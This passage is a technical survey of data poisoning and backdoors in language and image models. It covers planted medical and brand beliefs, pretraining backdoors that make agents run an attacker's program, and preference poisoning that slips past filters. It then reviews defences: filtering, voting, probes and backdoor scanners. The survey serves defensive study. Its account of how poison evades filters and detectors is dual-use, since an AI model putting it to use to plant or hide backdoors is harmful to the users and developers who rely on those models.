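Many large image datasets have a different weakness because they are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a website lets its registration lapse after the list is made, someone else can buy the address and show a different picture there. Controlling at least 0.01 per cent of the images in any one of ten popular datasets would have cost no more than $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues tested the consequences on a private copy of a dataset with about 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 of them made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of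 the time.

### Planted beliefs about medicine and brands

Medical misinformation planted in training data needs no trigger, because it can surface whenever a patient or doctor asks about the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. They found that replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with false medical claims made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 anti-vaccine articles, and the resulting model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content.

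The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge. Errors on one small subject, like errors in rare situations, hardly change an overall score. If one exam question in 100 concerned vaccines and poisoning made a model get an extra 5 per cent of those wrong, its total would fall by 0.05 percentage points. A hospital that chose a model by its exam score would have no reason to prefer the clean one.

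Graf and colleagues planted preferences between competing firms, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. They measured which of two otherwise identical answers was more likely under each model. The largest clean model favoured the attacker's preferred firm in 52.5 per cent of cases. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the figure rose to 71.5 per cent.

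Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. In the largest model, the preference fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model after the same fine-tuning. The smallest model kept more of the preference, with a remaining difference of 7.4 points. Planted preferences therefore look less dangerous in larger models, at least for claims of this kind. Testing only the pretrained model would exaggerate the effect users eventually encounter.

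### Backdoors planted in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on more text, as is normal. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers ran each configuration three times.

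The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other behaviours show up reliably only after fine-tuning. They tested each model on 300 passages of text, with and without the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

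This does not prove that 250 documents could plant something dangerous in a chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour.

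#### Survival through clean training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour through the whole training process. They built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. All later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on good examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

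The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a company's name in a file path, which could occur in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. They gave each agent 32 tries at every request. The table shows the average of three training runs for the more effective of two styles of planted document.

| Weights in the model | Trigger in an ordinary request: at least one success in 32 tries | The same, per try | Rare string: at least one success in 32 tries | The same, per try |
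|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An attacker with thousands of potential victims might care most about the results for 32 tries. The relevant figure for someone relying on a single output in an emergency is the rate per try, which is about one in two even for the largest model.

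The successes also clustered on certain requests, which set off the backdoor repeatedly, while others never did. If each try had an independent 10.9 per cent chance of success, 32 tries would produce at least one success about 97 per cent of the time, but the figure for the middle-sized model was only 51.9 per cent. Results for that model also varied between training runs, from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

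Clean training made the backdoor more effective in the largest model, where the ordinary trigger worked for 30.2 per cent of requests after pretraining and 92.0 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and that the backdoor appeared once fine-tuning taught it the format. Otherwise, the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and without the trigger they almost never issued the harmful command.

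#### When later training does suppress a backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Their trigger made models comply with harmful requests. When they poisoned about 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse (2 per cent), the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Training on preferred answers, without poisoned data, then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

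Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection of safe and unsafe answers, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The planted behaviours may explain it better. Safety data teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which opposes a backdoor that makes it comply, but such data have little to do with which command an agent should issue during a routine task. If this is right, clean training removes a planted behaviour only when some of the clean examples happen to contradict it.

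The backdoor could be suppressed without being removed. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned a small part of the preference data, it returned. With one common training method, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

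A larger dataset protects against poisoning if the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, because added clean text dilutes the poisoned examples. It offers no protection if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, and collecting more of the web gives the attacker more places to plant them.

Souly and colleagues' pretraining and fine-tuning results both support the second view. When they fine-tuned a model on a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 training runs on an agent with four billion weights. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the run's random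 starting conditions.

In the *SilentCall* experiments, the share of poisoned data still affected whether the planted behaviour stayed hidden. The model learned from the clean examples when not to show the behaviour, and with too few of them it showed the behaviour even without the trigger.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied a different kind of attack and found that its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The poisoned examples were short answers to everyday questions, written by a model instructed to favour something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that openly mentioned it, but models trained on the rest still named it more often as their favourite. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which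 were 40 per cent poisoned.

#### A possible reconciliation

These findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training examples that bear on the same behaviour. If 250 poisoned documents contain a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else, they are all of the training data about that phrase, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. The attack then depends only on whether 250 documents are enough for the model to learn the pattern. A general preference is different because ordinary answers also influence a model's tone and tastes. Each clean example can pull the model back towards neutral, so adding clean data weakens the attack. This explanation is a conjecture, because no experiment has compared both kinds of attack under the same conditions.

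Graf and colleagues' results complicate it. They planted beliefs rather than triggers, so the share should have mattered. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, which makes it possible to work out how much poison each one received:

| Weights in the model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the planted preference, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
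| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift far better than their share of the training data does. With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, both models shifted by around 10 points, although the larger one had seen eleven times as much clean text. At an equal share of 0.001 per cent, they shifted by 3.0 and 11.1 points. Perhaps few web pages compare these firms directly, so the extra clean text did little to contradict the planted claims. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

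Hu and colleagues' main comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share, because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text and received the same number. In some additional runs, they varied the two separately, using the rare trigger. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. The poisoned shares were 0.07, 0.025 and 0.01 per cent, respectively. Neither number nor share explains this pattern, which may be mostly chance because each model had only one run.

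The same runs show that 250 documents are not always enough. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five combinations of model and trigger, and the backdoor never worked. With 2,500 documents, it worked for 1.4 per cent of requests in the largest model and hardly at all in smaller ones. A backdoor that makes a model issue a specific command after several rounds of clean training is evidently harder to plant than one that makes it produce gibberish. A fixed number may well be enough for each behaviour, but that number can differ widely between behaviours.

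#### What the theory adds

Halder and colleagues' theory deals with general damage. They find that the damage in their language models grows roughly in proportion to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and a is not a whole number. If training responded smoothly to poison, a would be 2, and cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

They then studied a simplified learner whose data include rare but very informative examples. A method that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but also loses some of this information. The best compromise leads to one of two exponents, depending on how much data there is for each weight. A number q describes the data, with a higher q meaning that extreme examples are rarer:

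- If the examples and the weights grow in proportion, a = q/(q + 2).
- If examples become far more plentiful than weights, a = 2 − 2/q.

For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a quarter in the first case and about a twentieth in the second. Even where the damage depends on the poisoned share, then, the size of the effect depends on the amount of data. But the theory cannot settle the disagreement between Souly and Draganov, because Halder and colleagues measured how well models predict clean text and did not test any backdoor.

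### Systems that learn while people use them

In all these experiments, training ended before anyone used the model. Weeks or months normally pass between collecting web text and releasing a model, and the developer can notice problems at each stage. A system that learns continuously from its users shortens that interval, sometimes to hours, so new data can affect the model before anyone has read it.

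The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay would also repeat a sentence when a user told it to, so some of the worst messages involved no learning. Without a technical account from Microsoft, outsiders cannot tell how many of the messages came from changes to Tay's weights.

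Most chatbots today do not change their weights during a conversation. Some save notes about a user and read them later, but these notes are operational data, so deleting a false one solves the problem. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers poisoned an agent's stored memory.

Conversations and ratings can still shape the next version of a model. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this had helped make the model too flattering, though users had only rewarded answers they liked and no one had attacked the model.

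Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has used a much shorter cycle. In September 2025 it described training the model behind its code suggestions on whether users accepted or rejected them. Releasing a new version and collecting the responses for the next step took one and a half to two hours. Nobody can read so many responses in that time, so any check has to be automatic.

Short cycles could also make it easier for an attacker to supply a large share of the data. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 false ratings to a service. Those ratings would make up 0.01 per cent of an archive of ten million, but 10 per cent of the data for an update trained on only the latest 10,000. How much harm this does depends on the training method. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 2 per cent of the preference data was enough on its own with one method, while 5 per cent was not enough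 with another.

A developer who can release a new version in two hours can release a correction just as quickly, but people may act on several faulty versions before anyone notices.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Souly, Hu, Graf, Alber and their colleagues trained their own models for their experiments and poisoned them, showing what planted data can do once it is in a training set. Graf and Carlini showed that there are ways to get planted data into real datasets. None of these studies traced planted text from a live website into a commercial model.

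Carlini and colleagues looked for attackers who had already bought lapsed web addresses. In one dataset of about three million images, they found a single suspicious address, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In the dataset of 400 million images, they found no sign of an attack. Their search covered one route of attack and two datasets, and ended in 2022. The result is weak evidence about backdoors in general, since a successful backdoor would stay hidden until someone used its trigger.

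Poisoning a real training set may also be harder than the experiments suggest. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting material into a training set, not producing enough of it. Attackers must also choose the poisoned data before the developer inspects the data and the model.

#### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most discussed suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which researches disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published more than three million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, and the project suggested that their purpose might be to influence language models.

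In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of their answers, and some cited the network's sites as sources. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the network was succeeding.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that conclusion later in 2025 in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They questioned four chatbots and found false claims in 5 per cent of the answers and references to the network in 8 per cent. The references tended to appear on topics that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had probably used the network's articles because better sources were scarce, and they saw little sign of successful manipulation.

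Some of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked about stories that the network was known to have spread, so its result is a fair test of the danger on those subjects but a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet the false claims. The study by Alyukov and colleagues was small, and its low average does not rule out much higher rates on particular subjects.

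Neither study isolated the effect of training. A chatbot that links to an article has usually found it through a web search while preparing the answer, so the article is operational data. To test for poisoning, researchers would have to switch off web search and ask about claims that only the network had made. They could also compare models trained before and after a claim first appeared.

The two explanations also overlap, because a propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would do well to exploit a shortage of sources deliberately, by writing about subjects that nobody else covers. For the repair, it matters more whether the false claim reached the chatbot through web search or through training. The developer can block the network's sites from web searches within minutes, but a model that learned the claim in training may still repeat it, without a link that would warn the reader.

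## Finding or neutralising poisoned data

A developer can try to keep poisoned text out of the training set or, if that fails, train in a way that limits its influence. People who receive only the finished model can do neither, so they have to look for the poison's effects in the model.

### Filtering and rewriting the data

Before training, a developer can search the examples for signs of tampering. The simplest filter counts how often each word occurs in the suspect data and compares the counts with those in a trusted dataset. This takes little longer than reading the files, and a made-up trigger word stands out. Other filters use a model to convert each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar numbers, and then look for separate clusters or outliers. A developer can also have a language model judge every example, or have it paraphrase them all, which may remove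 poison that depends on exact wording.

Checking data with a language model is much slower than counting words. At 50 examples a second, a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples would take about 17 minutes, but a billion web pages would take 231 days. Using more computers would shorten this but cost more.

Draganov and colleagues first tried such filters on attacks from earlier research. When the trigger was the invented word "BadMagick", the word filter and the judge both found every poisoned example. In another dataset, which was about Israeli dishes and contained no odd words, the word filter found none of the poisoned examples, while a judge given a description of the attack found them all.

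On a clean dataset, the word filter mistakenly flagged 3.6 per cent of the examples and the judge flagged 7.8 per cent. These false alarms matter less than those in a missile warning, because most models can do without a few per cent of their data. But a filter that removes unusual examples may delete the few records of a rare situation and create a coverage gap.

### Subliminal learning

These filters depend on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that data can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second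 model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

One hypothesis is that a model's outputs are entangled, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers slightly more likely, and training on those numbers makes "cat" more likely. Unrelated models would have different entanglements, which would explain why the trait hardly passed between them, for example from GPT-4o to Qwen.

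Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction that came before each request. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 50.4 per cent afterwards, but only 12.9 per cent when the researchers left out the instruction used during fine-tuning.

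Number sequences would therefore be an unreliable way to attack a model. Draganov and colleagues obtained a sturdier effect with ordinary text.

### Poison that a fully informed defender cannot filter out

Draganov and colleagues took the everyday questions for their attack from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset with 52,000 examples. The preferences they planted were for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. They trained four main students on a teacher's short answers: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini, and two models with openly available weights, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B. Unlike the number sequences, this data passed on the preference even when teacher and student came from different companies.

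The researchers then tried 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. Some of the others had information that no real defender would have. One judge knew the target and the method and had seen examples, one word filter could compare the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset, and one classifier had been trained on real poisoned examples from the same attack.

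None of the word filters or judges caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, barely above their false alarm rates on clean data. Filtering at that rate barely changes the mixture. For example, if 40 per cent of a dataset is poisoned, removing 6 per cent of the poisoned examples and 4 per cent of the clean ones lowers the poisoned share to 39.5 per cent.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the planted favourite after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

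| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter with a clean version for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Clustering of internal representations | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

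Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so gaps of 10 or 15 points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing cut three of the four preferences by half or more in GPT-4.1 Mini, but only the preference for Stalin fell that much in the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the effect marginal, which understates it. Paraphrasing is evidently worth trying but cannot be relied on.

The experiment may have tested the defences more severely than a real attack would. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, whereas an outsider would usually control only a small part of the data, and this attack weakens as the poisoned share falls. The researchers did use a half-poisoned dataset to plant a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned, and it also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. But a preference for a religion or a politician is a mild behaviour,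 and nobody has shown that such inconspicuous text could make an agent run a harmful command. The researchers also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. The study proves that checking examples cannot guarantee clean data, but it gives little indication of how often real poison would get through.

### Letting many models vote

A developer who cannot find the poison can still limit how much harm each poisoned example does. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example cannot move the others. All the models then vote on each new input. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

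Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a scan shows a tumour, and 620 say yes and 380 no. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. If n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up, the number of inserted examples that cannot change the result is

(n₁ − n₂)/2 = (620 − 380)/2 = 120

Switching 120 votes would produce a 500–500 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed rule, so the guarantee covers exactly 120 insertions or deletions if the rule favours "yes" and 119 if it favours "no". Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion and can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only about 60 altered examples.

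The guarantee does not depend on what the poisoned examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is also useful within a decision window, because each answer comes with its vote count. A doctor who saw a vote of 510 to 490 would know that ten poisoned examples might have decided it. But the doctor would also need some idea of how many examples an attacker could have planted. Protection against the 250 documents in Souly's experiments would require a vote of at least about 750 to 250.

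The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and on MNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits. The median guarantee in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which the system's answers were still correct and guaranteed for half the test images. Total training time on a single graphics processor is the time per model multiplied by the number of models.

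| Data | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Median guarantee | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None | 5 hours |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 6.6 hours |

With 1,000 models, each one learned from about 50 photographs, and the vote was wrong more often than right. For digits, which are much easier to recognise, voting reduced accuracy only slightly. The developer can train the models in parallel, but the system has to run all of them for every input.

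The method works far better if only the labels are in doubt, because every model can then learn general features from all the photographs, and only the labels have to be divided up. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0 per cent accuracy with a median guarantee against 392 changed labels. The guarantee also covers honest mistakes, since the calculation does not depend on why a label is wrong. But 392 is only 0.8 per cent of the labels, and carelessness alone can produce more errors than that.

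*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its central conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, so a much less demanding guarantee may not exist. This is a problem for language models because dividing 500 billion tokens among 1,000 models would leave each with 500 million, far too few to train a capable chatbot.

### Questioning the finished model

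Because a backdoor can leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged, an audit looks for unwanted behaviour more directly.

Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on a model with a planted preference for Reagan. One audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another assesses the conversation. Its scores for the poisoned model hardly differed from those for a clean one. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A language model that judged the answers flagged 100 per cent of the evaluations of the poisoned model as suspicious, but also 30 per cent of those of the clean one. Simple questions worked substantially less well on a backdoored version, which behaved differently only when someone mentioned Reagan.

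Such audits don't require access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger, but they depend on the planted behaviour showing up in ordinary conversation, which a competent attacker would avoid.

### Probes of internal activity

Someone who has the weights can also use a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity on an input whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected imminent misbehaviour in backdoored models with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input more than 99 times in 100. Some of these probes were based on generic contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

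Building those probes did not require knowing the trigger, but a probe reacts only when the trigger is present. If an auditor ran a million prompts without the trigger through the model, the probe would not detect anything. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking that it is safe beforehand.

They also do not show how to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language.

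### Scanners for backdoors

A scanner looks for a backdoor without waiting for someone to use it. Three scanners from 2026 do this in different ways, and none needs to be given the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors by drawing out the poisoned examples that backdoored models tend to memorise. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner picks out the fragments that recur most and tests how the model reacts to them. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten best candidates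 change the model's answers.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models differ most. Triggering prompts stand out, and so do prompts related to the trigger, which give an investigator a clue to what it is. For a backdoor that responded to effusive praise of Harry Potter, the gap on triggering prompts was about 200 times the normal variation.

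*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a trigger in a suspect model's weights without running it. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tuning run amplifies some tokens, so the method compares these scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. In a test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

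| Scanner | What it needs besides the suspect's weights | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing; it only runs the model | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, ordinary prompts and a short fine-tuning run | Ranks suspicious prompts instead of giving a verdict | No rate, for the same reason |
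| Khilar | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 on two small models | 0 of 6 clean models |

These samples are too small to show that the false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13 clean models.

#### Why the detection rates may not carry over

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights. For the fixed-output backdoors, half the examples in their fine-tuning sets were poisoned, which made them easier for a model to memorise. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions might leave weaker traces. Haselhorst and colleagues found little sign of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own, although their method could strengthen it. The insecure-code test also required some prior knowledge of what to look for, because the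 last step of the Microsoft scanner measured security holes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one layer among several, and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

The other two scanners also have gaps. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers in their test collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The scanner would be less helpful to an investigator whose collection had none. Khilar's test worked on models with a few hundred million weights, but an attacker who trained a model specifically to pass it could hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor.

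Detectors can also struggle with weak backdoors, whose triggers often fail. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began work in 2020. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The performance of detectors for smaller question-answering models fell much less. The largest of Hu's poisoned agents issued the harmful command in about half of all tries, so its backdoor would count as weak by this standard, but it could still do serious damage.

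TrojAI also found that methods which examine only the weights get much worse as models grow. Khilar cites a similar result, in which detectors of poisoned add-on weights were perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but only modestly better than chance at seven billion. Methods that search for the trigger by running the model worsened less as models grew but took far more computing.

Clean models also caused false alarms, because some had learned shortcuts that behaved like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. Such an alarm is still useful to someone about to rely on the model, because the shortcut can cause a wrong answer even though nobody planted it.

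Knowing the bad behaviour is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers that were ideas, such as a particular year, instead of fixed strings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor in some kinds of network so well that no practical test will find it. A backdoor planted through poisoned data may be easier to detect. The model has to learn the trigger from examples, and one theoretical argument holds that a trigger simple enough to learn this way is also simple enough to recover from the weights. Khilar's results fit this argument but come from models far smaller than those in most products.

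### Defences for someone with only the finished model

An organisation that receives a finished model benefits from filtering, paraphrasing and voting only if the supplier applied them. If it can only send prompts to the model over the internet, it has to rely on ordinary tests and audits, which are weak against backdoors. If it has the weights, it can also use probes and scanners. The Microsoft scanner is the easiest to apply because it needs no other model. Khilar's method requires the original model and clean fine-tuned versions of it, and the organisation would have to trust all of them.

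A clean scan is still useful. Suppose one in 100 models in a public collection has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 88 with a backdoor and 495 without, so a flagged model would have only a 15 per cent chance of having a backdoor. It would pass the other 9,417 models, 12 of which would have one. Passing the scan would therefore reduce the risk from one in 100 to about one in 785, provided that attackers used the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

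The organisation would have to do this before anyone relied on the model, because Haselhorst's method includes a training run, and BAIT, a rival to Microsoft's scanner, failed to finish within 24 hours on one family of small models. If a scan recovers the trigger, the organisation can prepare a filter that takes a fraction of a second to block inputs containing it. The filter should also block near matches. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

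## Detecting unreliable output while the system is running

A filter that blocks a known trigger helps only against a fault that someone has already found. For other faults, a system can estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If the estimate is too low, the system can decline to answer or switch to a simpler or safer fallback mode.

### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest estimate is the probability that a classifier already attaches to its chosen answer, which takes no extra time. It is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To check this, testers sort labelled cases into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

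ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a system gives 600 answers with 95 per cent confidence and 90 per cent of them are right, and another 400 with 70 per cent confidence and 70 per cent of them are right, its calibration error is (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.03.

Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence without retraining. Developers divide the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the leading answer a probability of 94 per cent, and dividing them by 2 lowers this to 74 per cent without changing which answer leads.

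Calibration is measured as an average over the test cases, so confidence scores can fail to reveal a coverage gap. The vet's classifier could be perfectly calibrated for cats and dogs and still classify a pony as a dog with complete confidence. Calibration also depends on the labels. Where labellers missed 30 per cent of tumours, the model assigned a tumour probability of 49 per cent to scans whose true probability was 70 per cent. A calibration check using the same labellers would not detect this error, because they would label 49 per cent of those scans "tumour".

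### Distance from the training examples

A pony's weight is far from that of any animal in the vet's data, and a system can measure this directly. If the dogs weighed 20 kg on average with a standard deviation of 5 kg, a 200 kg pony is 36 standard deviations away. For images, a common method applies the same idea to the model's internal activity:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

In this formula for the Mahalanobis distance, z is the list of numbers the model computes from the new input, μ is the average list for the training examples, and Σ describes how those numbers vary together. The developer calculates μ and Σ in advance, so each check adds very little time. A short distance shows only that the training data contained similar inputs, not that their labels were right.

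*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detectors of unfamiliar input on seven benchmarks. In one experiment, models were trained to classify skin lesions using only images without ink marks or colour charts, and the detectors were then tested on whether they flagged images that had them. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC (the chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one) was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black, although red looks more like the lesions. This is probably because the method gives less weight to features that vary a lot in the training data, and colour was one of them. Missing such images matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 on those with purple.

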